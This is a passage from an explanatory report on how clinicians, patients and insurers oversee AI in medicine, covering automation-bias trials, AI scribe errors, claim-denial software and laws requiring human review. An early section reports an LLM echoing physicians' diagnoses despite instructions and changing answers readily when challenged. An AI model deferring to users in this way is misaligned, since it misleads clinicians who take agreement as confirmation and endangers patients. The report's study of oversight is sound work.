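Physicians did better with either procedure than with ordinary references. This suggests that much of the problem in the earlier trial was getting a good answer out of GPT-4, although the physicians in the new trial also had more experience with LLMs. The 75% comes from the physician-first group's answers before they saw the AI's. Some of their later improvement could come from taking a second look at the case, but that can't explain the AI-first group's score.

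The overall difference between the AI-first and physician-first groups could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's is the standard protection against automation bias, but the AI in this trial was usually right, so being swayed by it usually helped. None of the cases contained planted errors, and the result might well reverse with a weaker model. The AI's opinion also sometimes made physicians' answers worse. In the physician-first group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

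The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses only 3% of the time when it went first, but 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. LLMs tend to agree with their users, so part of the AI's second opinion just repeated the physician's, and a doctor who takes that agreement as confirmation makes the same mistake as the radiologist with the shadow.

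The same tendency makes it less reassuring that a model corrects itself when challenged. One physician in the trial pointed out that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F didn't have a fever, and the AI thanked the physician and corrected itself. AMIE also corrected its hallucinations when cardiologists asked about them. The doctors were right in both cases, but a model that changes its answer easily may also do so when the doctor is wrong.

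A clinic could get two independent opinions by running the AI on the test results and the patient's own account, and hiding its answer until the clinician has recorded her diagnosis. This is harder when the software reads the clinician's notes, as AI Consult does in Kenya, because the notes contain her thinking. It also takes longer. In Everett's trial, physicians who followed the instructions spent about a minute and a half more per case when they answered before seeing the AI's answer.

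### Explanations, training and warning lights

Regulators often recommend that AI systems explain their predictions so that clinicians can spot errors. Jabbour's experiment tested this with images highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. With the standard models, clinicians who saw predictions and explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than without AI, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). With the biased models, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

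Clinicians should have been able to tell from the explanations that the models were biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some explanations highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with why a patient can't breathe. Highlighting shows which part of an image the software used but not what it concluded from that part, and a hurried clinician can assume a sensible reason. In another experiment, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the predictions came with highlighting. The last increase was not statistically significant.

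Written reasoning is easier to check against the patient's record. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared formats for an LLM's answer in a randomized experiment with radiology cases, and found that physicians corrected more of the LLM's errors when the answer set out the reasoning behind a diagnosis. This is the best evidence that an explanation can help physicians catch more errors. But Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

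A change to an AI system can also increase trust without helping people find its mistakes. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to judge o3's answers to 315 cases. With its tools switched on, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, could look things up and show its steps. In one case it first chose adenosine for a racing heart, then found a guideline warning against the drug for people with asthma and switched to verapamil. The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools in 84% of cases, though they still trusted some wrong answers. The study's measure of over-reliance is rather harsh, because the physicians had to rank one of three answers first even if all were wrong.

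Qazi's trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial can't show this because every participant had taken the training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 of its participants had been trained. To find out what training does, researchers would have to assign it at random and then test both groups with a mixture of right and wrong advice.

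Qazi's team has since tested warnings about specific answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation. Their scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

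This is promising, but the traffic light came from the average rating of three other LLMs, so the physicians were partly relying on a second automated check. Other models can probably spot an error that researchers inserted into an otherwise good answer, but they may share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, because LLMs learn from much of the same text. In that case the light would be green even though the answer was wrong. The published summary also combines the cases with sound and flawed advice, so it doesn't show whether the lights made physicians catch more errors, accept more good advice, or both.

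### When the patient is the reviewer

Many people now ask an LLM about their symptoms before they see a clinician, and sometimes instead of seeing one. The patient is then the only person who can correct a wrong answer.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home.

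| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the LLMs | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used an LLM did no better than the comparison group at choosing the right level of care or naming a relevant condition. Participants often left out relevant symptoms when they talked to the LLM. The LLMs often mentioned a relevant condition among others, but the participant then didn't include it in the final answer.

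Automation bias doesn't explain most of this, because people failed to use a good answer far more often than they accepted a terrible one. They also couldn't tell which of several suggestions deserved attention. A physician who gets a vague answer knows what to ask next, but a worried person with a headache may not know that it matters how quickly the headache started.

All three models are old, and a newer one might get more details through better questions instead of relying on the user to volunteer everything. The participants were also acting out a written description. Someone who really has the headache knows things the description leaves out, but may be frightened and in pain. A repeat with current models should still test them with real people, because the LLMs' excellent scores on the full descriptions did not predict how badly the conversations would go.

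### Losing the skill to check

Even a good reviewer may get worse at the job if she rarely does it without help. The most frequently cited evidence for this deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced software to highlight polyps on the screen. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

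| | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Three months before the software arrived | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Three months after, software switched off | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| Three months after, software switched on | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% made the news. If doctors really did get that much worse at working unaided within a few months, software that helps them today could leave patients less safe whenever it isn't available.

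The last row makes the result harder to interpret, because doctors found fewer adenomas after the software arrived even when they were using it. Perhaps they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or perhaps something else changed at the same time. The centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, 74% more than in the earlier one, and doctors with fuller schedules may look less carefully. The patients may also have been different. The study covered only 19 doctors and had no group assigned to go without the software throughout, so it can't separate these explanations.

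Even if the software was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively when no box appears. That is a habit of attention, which she might reverse after a week without the software. A real loss of skill would take longer to repair, and would be worse for trainees who had never learned to search unaided.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, offer a clearer way to think about this. They separate the effects of a tool according to whether the clinician has used it before and whether she has it now. In an invented example, researchers measure four groups of similar doctors in the same month:

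| Past year | This month | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 75% |
| No AI | AI for the first time | 82% |
| AI | AI | 80% |
| AI | No AI | 70% |

The immediate effect of the tool is a gain of 7 points (82 − 75). The habituation effect, the change as doctors get used to the tool, is a loss of 2 points (80 − 82). The global effect is the sum of these two, a gain of 5 points (80 − 75). The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the tool with those who never had it, and here it is a loss of 5 points (70 − 75).

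A hospital that measured only the global effect would be satisfied with the tool and would notice the other effects only when the tool was unavailable. The Polish study reports a figure for the last row, but for the first row it has only data from the same centers at an earlier, less busy time.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects with a design in which some clinicians always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest start and stop using it on random dates. Few researchers have tried anything similar. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, and only 51 dealt with repeated exposure at all. A hospital with many clinicians could start smaller by switching the tool off on some days for randomly chosen clinicians, supervising them more closely on those days, and checking whether their unaided work gets worse over the year.

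## AI-written notes and messages that a clinician must check

LLMs also do some of clinicians' paperwork, and clinicians check the text by reading it before they sign or send it. An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the note for the medical record. Other software drafts replies to messages patients send through online portals.

### From recording to signature

A scribe does more than transcribe speech. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study from England, describes the stages. Microphones and software pick out the speech and separate the speakers, and an LLM turns the transcript into a structured note. Errors can enter at every stage:

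| Step | Possible omission | Possible false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the visit | Anything the clinician sees or does without mentioning it | One person's words attributed to another |
| Transcribing | Words that the microphone doesn't pick up | A misheard drug name or dose |
| Writing the note | Facts that the LLM leaves out as unimportant | An examination that never took place |
| Checking and signing | Facts that the clinician has forgotten | An error that she reads past |

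*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of errors in AI-written notes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which wasn't the plan, and a third left out a patient's weight loss and fatigue.

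*AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) cites a survey in which a meaningful proportion of patients said they might withhold sensitive information if a device was listening, so some information may never reach the recording.

When an LLM drafts a reply to a portal message, it works from what the patient wrote and whatever parts of the record the software supplies. It can leave out a warning because the patient didn't mention a symptom or the software didn't supply the relevant page. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a health system where adding the latest assessment and plan to the prompt made some replies useful. A clinician checking a scribe's note was present at the visit, but one checking a drafted reply may not have seen the patient for months, so she has to open the chart to find out whether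 a fluent answer is right.

### Drafts with planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested this kind of check in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary care physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

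On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed them all. Their catch rate of about a third was lower than the 42% among Penda's clinicians in Kenya. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

Physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, epocrates reports, or seven to nine of the 20 physicians for each draft. But 13 to 15 failed to fix each error, so another four to eight must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that treats every edited message as checked would overlook these cases.

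As in the diagnostic experiments, automation bias probably contributed, and no real patient was at risk. Doctors also make mistakes in replies they write from scratch, so the simulation doesn't show how many errors the drafts add.

### Most drafted replies go unused

In daily work, clinicians can and usually do ignore a poor draft. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* covers more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Clinicians started from the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Hu and colleagues list rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% from pilots at other American health systems. In one of these pilots, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

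This reluctance probably protects patients, because clinicians who discard four drafts in five are likely to discard some dangerous ones. Hu's team also describes a simulation with cancer patients' messages in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models may do better.

The drafts also save little time. At NYU, the median reply took 331 seconds when the clinician started from the draft and 355 seconds when she started from scratch, a difference of 24 seconds. Clinicians used about 19 of every 100 drafts, so they saved less than eight minutes per 100 drafts. Spending six seconds looking at each of the 81 unused drafts would cancel that saving. The true saving may be smaller, since clinicians chose when to use a draft and may have chosen the easier messages.

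In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians given AI-drafted replies spent longer reading messages, took no less time to reply and sent longer replies. In another, times didn't change, but clinicians reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload, perhaps because editing feels easier than writing from scratch.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) suggests that the problem persisted after the early pilots. Researchers used a tool that compares AI-generated replies with real ones to analyze 146,000 portal conversations, and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. They seem to have based this conclusion on comparing texts rather than timing physicians.

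### What the trials of scribes measured

The evidence for ambient scribes is better. Paul Lukac's team at UCLA randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use another scribe called Nabla, or work as usual for two months (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025). In a Wisconsin trial, 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to start using a scribe called Abridge in one of three waves (Afshar and Baumann, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

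| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the scribe | About a third of visits | Median of 71% |
| Time on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), no clear change with DAX | About 20 minutes less a day (15 to 26) |
| Exhaustion | Lower with DAX, probably lower with Nabla | Share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56% to 35% |
| Information about errors | Physicians' ratings and one mild adverse event | Quality scores for 7,966 notes |

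The Wisconsin trial's figure for time on notes excludes a few extreme measurements. After a similar correction, the reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant. Professional fulfillment, one of the trial's two main outcomes, rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe and reported their own exhaustion, so enthusiasm for the new tool could explain some of the improvement. The trials are still more convincing than *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days but had no comparison group.

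Time savings in ordinary use are also modest. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarizes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, in which those who adopted AI scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in those hours, this is 48 seconds per patient. The savings also depend on what the AI scribe is compared with. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency department where, for adult patients, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

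These benefits are all to clinicians, and neither trial tested whether patients were safer. UCLA's physicians used the scribes in about 15,000 visits with one mild adverse event recorded, but that count depends on somebody noticing harm and connecting it with a note. The same physicians said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Coiera and Fraile-Navarro consider the safety of scribes an urgent unanswered question. They also point out that exhausted clinicians make mistakes, so scribes might prevent some errors while introducing others.

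Voluntary reports can't show how often AI-written notes contain errors. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback on such notes from 50,123 visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Physicians left written comments on 467 of them, and one physician wrote 151 of those comments. Most of the physicians (415 of 470) wrote no comments. Wrong drug names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments. Dai's team warns that the lack of a comment doesn't mean a note was correct, because physicians may fix an error without reporting it.

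### How many notes contain errors

Physicians at UC Davis evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. They found accidental omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they judged that an uncorrected error could cause serious harm. If that rate held for all 7,545 notes in the two-month pilot, about 400 contained such an error before review. The same rate in San Francisco would mean about 2,650 such notes, nearly six times the number of comments of any kind, though the two hospitals may have used different products.

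Other studies report error rates from 1% to 70%, partly because they count different things. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had medical residents act out real consultations from scripts, and found errors in 31 of 44 draft notes (70%). *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which 1.47% of sentences contained invented information. At that rate, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one invention (1 − 0.9853²⁰), assuming that inventions occur independently in each sentence.

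The measured error rate also depends on how strict the reviewer is. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. An AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors and set aside those it considered unimportant. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute each of the rest. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. In a sample of the suspected errors, the share the reviewer upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0% when the researchers told it to be lenient about accepting them. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know how each vendor counted errors.

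Clinicians' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits, a difference of 11 percentage points.

### Why a missing fact is harder to notice

In Biro's scribe study, 88 of the 127 errors were omissions. Biro and colleagues explain that these may be the hardest errors to catch because a clinician can recognize a false statement when she reads it, but to notice an omission she has to remember what the note leaves out.

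Two of the scribes that Fox's team tested described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The doctor who took the call should spot this error immediately if she reads that part of the note. But suppose a patient mentioned weight loss while putting on his coat, and the scribe left it out. If the doctor has since seen six other patients, nothing in the note will remind her. The next doctor to open the record will think that the patient's weight is stable or that nobody asked.

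Omissions are harder to notice after a delay. The UC Davis physicians typically evaluated a note about four hours after the visit. They found omissions in 18% of notes, which is probably an underestimate because they couldn't notice a missing detail that they had also forgotten.

Writing the note used to provide some protection. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that clinicians work out what matters and test their ideas about the patient as they write. Reading someone else's summary may not prompt the same thinking.

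Linking each sentence to its source would help clinicians catch some errors. A doctor who doubts the instruction to start aspirin could click on it and hear what she said. A link to the audio is better than one to the transcript, which may repeat a misheard drug name. But even an accurate link can mislead. Fox's team found notes that recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it. A link to the moment when the clinician first proposed the treatment would seem to confirm the error.

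When a note omits a fact, there is no sentence for the doctor to click. The software could instead highlight passages of the transcript that the note doesn't use. This would reveal the weight loss, but the doctor would also have to read through highlighted small talk. Another AI could narrow down the highlighted passages, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) warns that such checkers are much better at verifying what a note contains than at spotting what it lacks. One prompt reproduced in the paper directs the checker to whatever the note words differently from the transcript, which is a poor way to find facts that the note leaves out. In Wisconsin, an LLM seems to have produced the quality scores, so the high average for thoroughness is weak evidence that the notes were complete.

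Neither kind of link can recover something that nobody said aloud, such as a rash the doctor saw but didn't describe, though video might. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as audio on simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong. Only 10 of these errors were omissions, and the other 36 were false entries, such as recording a prawn allergy as "no known allergies".

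### The time a proper check takes

If a note takes five minutes to write and two minutes to check properly, an AI scribe saves three minutes. A doctor who checks faster saves more time but is less likely to find an error.

The table extends this to a doctor who signs 20 notes a day, 220 days a year, when one draft in 20 contains a serious error. All the numbers, including the catch rates, are invented.

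| Time spent checking each note | Time saved per day | Catch rate | Serious errors signed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 60 minutes | 80% | 44 |
| 1 minute | 80 minutes | 60% | 88 |
| 30 seconds | 90 minutes | 35% | 143 |
| None | 100 minutes | 0% | 220 |

Cutting the check from two minutes to 30 seconds saves the doctor another half hour a day but adds 99 serious errors a year to her patients' records. She notices the extra time every evening but may never hear about the errors.

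Studies that measure only time have the same problem, because time can fall either when the drafts are good or when clinicians check them poorly. The main outcome at UCLA was time spent on notes, so a physician who signed every note unread would have achieved the best possible result. This doesn't mean that UCLA's physicians were careless.

Counting edits doesn't fully show how carefully physicians check notes. At UC Davis, the median note had 9% of its words changed, and physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the notes they evaluated. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, and the figures don't show whether the first had better drafts or read them less carefully. To find out, a hospital would have to know which notes contained errors, for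 example by planting errors in some of them.

How the clinic uses the saved time also affects the check. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a multisite study in which documentation time fell modestly and weekly visits rose modestly. If the clinic in the example filled the doctor's 60 minutes with three more 20-minute appointments, she would have three more notes to check and none of that time left to check them.

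## Insurance denials and the laws that require a human decision

American health insurers check whether care is medically necessary, and therefore covered, in a process called utilization review. They do this before treatment (prior authorization), during it, or when the bill arrives. Laws in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. A doctor who signs a denial, unlike one who signs an AI-written note, usually hasn't met the patient and may work for the company that saves money by refusing to pay. Two groups of patients are now suing over how much review these doctors actually do once software has sorted the cases.

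### Cigna's PxDx

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna sent a letter, signed by one of its medical directors, refusing to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, that director denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

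The denial came from a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis":

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it will pay for each.
2. Software compares the codes on a doctor's bill with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
3. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs the denial.

The software applies fixed rules, so it isn't AI in the sense of a model that learns from data. The dispute is about the third step. ProPublica, citing internal documents, reports that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to deny 50. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject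 claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 30 doctors over those two months. Three medical directors signed at least 264,000 of the denials.

A proper review could also cost more than the denial saved. When Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. It added the test. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor looking at it, can cost a few hundred dollars.

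Cigna replies that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that the denials are less than 1% of all its claims. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in those two months. But the payment rate doesn't answer the complaint, which is about whether the remaining denials were right. In a 2023 statement, Cigna also says that the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anybody from getting care. That fairly distinguishes it from prior authorization, although a patient who gets an unexpected bill may skip the next test.

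Appeals are a poor substitute for a review. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden did, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. A reviewer from another company overturned the denial seven months after the blood test.

In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a different part of its business, patients appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80% of those appeals, ProPublica reported from a congressional inquiry. Appeals therefore overturned about 16 of every 100 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% rate may not hold for the other denials, but the figures are no evidence that those denials were all correct.

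A class action filed against Cigna in California in July 2023 alleges that the company's doctors approved denials in batches without opening patients' files, according to Healthcare Dive. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that Cigna had used PxDx to deny their treatment.

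Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on August 24, the two sides proposed October 29 as the date for the remaining plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The trial is scheduled for November 30, 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has ruled on whether Cigna's reviews were adequate, and the 1.2-second figure still rests on journalists' reading of company documents.

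### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The second case involves a prediction about each patient. After a hospital stay, an older person may need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, pay for this care only while the patient meets Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these stays with a tool called nH Predict. The tool uses data on similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much they will recover and what help they will need at discharge.

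The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage. In their complaint, filed in November 2023, they put the tool's error rate at 90%. Like Cigna's 80%, that figure is a share of only the denials that patients appealed, so it may not reflect the error rate across all denials. The plaintiffs also allege that naviHealth pressured its staff to keep stays close to the predicted length.

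UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who decide each one under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The directors train for eight to twelve weeks. The company says coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorization since May 2023.

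Even if all of this is true, the tool could still affect denials by influencing when patients' stays are reviewed. According to the same memorandum, coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates, though the company says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgment. Each review is a chance to end coverage. Suppose, for illustration, that a physician wrongly ends coverage in 5% of reviews. A patient who has one review has a 5% chance of losing coverage wrongly. With four reviews, the chance is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴), even if a physician made every decision and never saw the prediction. Some reviews are necessary because Medicare pays only for patients who still need the care, but the risk of a wrongful denial depends on when reviews happen as well as on who makes the decision.

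In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith, because its plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions. The patients' right to a human decision in this case therefore depends on those documents, and the legal question is narrower than whether the denials were medically right.

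The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations about care. These documents could show whether coordinators had any practical authority to disagree with the prediction. The order does not require UnitedHealth to produce the source code, and it does not resolve whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

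It also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the allegations, but the company began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase doesn't show which caused it.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defense about the premiums customers paid (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

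### What American law asks of the person who signs

Laws written since these reports are meant to stop software from denying care by itself. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical issues to decide that care isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An insurer's software may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.

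California's law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, and it applies to reviews after treatment. Cigna's point that PxDx isn't AI would therefore make no difference there. This breadth is sensible, since a wrongful denial does the patient the same harm whether it came from a neural network or a list. The law doesn't reach everyone, though, because federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage and the plans that large employers fund themselves.

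Medicare's own rules, in force since 2024, require a physician or other professional with suitable expertise to review a case before a Medicare Advantage plan denies care as unnecessary. The plan must consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued guidance with an example very close to nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict the length of a stay, but it can't end coverage based on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient.

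| Rule | What must happen before a denial | Protection against deference |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A qualified professional considers the clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Medicare Advantage | A professional with suitable expertise applies Medicare's criteria to the patient | Somebody else has to decide an appeal |
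| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director reviews each denial individually | The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation |

Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, comes closest to prohibiting the batch approvals that ProPublica described. Other states word their laws differently. Under Nebraska's LB 77, AI may not be the "sole basis" for denying care as unnecessary, but an insurer could argue that any human involvement satisfies this. Texas's SB 815 goes further by forbidding an automated system to make even part of an adverse decision.

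None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. Medicare Advantage plans do have a maximum, which is seven days for a standard prior authorization request and 72 hours for an urgent one. These limits protect patients from long waits, but they also push reviewers to be quick, and a plan with too few doctors can meet them by having its doctors read less of each patient's records.

A minimum review time would be easy to evade, since a doctor could leave a file open while she did something else. A more useful rule would make insurers publish how many denials each reviewer signs, how long the reviews take and how often the reviewer rejects the software's suggestion. An insurer would find it hard to defend a reviewer who signed 60,000 denials a month and reversed none. At least some of the information needed exists, since Cigna's medical directors already received a monthly scorecard of the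 PxDx cases they had cleared.

Both California and Medicare require insurers to explain their denials. A stated reason gives the patient something to dispute, even though it doesn't prove that anybody thought carefully. Van Terheyden found the first letter vague. The second gave a specific reason, that he had no earlier deficiency on record, and the flaw in that reason was easy to see.

The biggest gap is that the reviewer need not be independent, since all three laws in the table let the insurer employ the doctor who makes the first decision. The rules already required a doctor's judgment when PxDx was running. California required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and a former Cigna official told ProPublica that the company's lawyers had approved the system. Another requirement for a human decision may achieve little unless a regulator checks what the human does.

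### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization before January 2026, when CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. CMS planned to run it through 2031. Technology companies use AI and other software to screen requests for certain services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis.

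Software can approve a request, but a licensed clinician has to make any decision that it doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. Dividing the work this way makes sense, because a wrong approval usually costs money while a wrong denial can cost a patient necessary care. (A wrong approval can also expose somebody to pointless surgery.)

The payment is harder to justify because CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for their performance on other measures. The clinician who is supposed to stop a wrongful denial therefore works for a company that may earn more if the denial stands. CMS can audit decisions and penalize companies for poor ones, and providers can resubmit requests or appeal. An independent sample of denials would be a better test of the decisions than appeals, since it would include patients who gave up.

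### What the law expects of clinical software

In hospitals and clinics, reviewers usually want the patient to get the right care, so regulators have focused on whether they can judge the software's output. The EU AI Act divides responsibility for ensuring this between the company that makes a high-risk system and the hospital that uses it.

Article 14 requires a design that lets the person overseeing the system understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help her remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as *The EU AI Act* quotes it. Neither article expressly requires time, one of the four conditions for meaningful oversight. A court might decide that a doctor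 with 30 seconds per case lacks the necessary support, but the hospital could reply that it trained her and gave her an override button.

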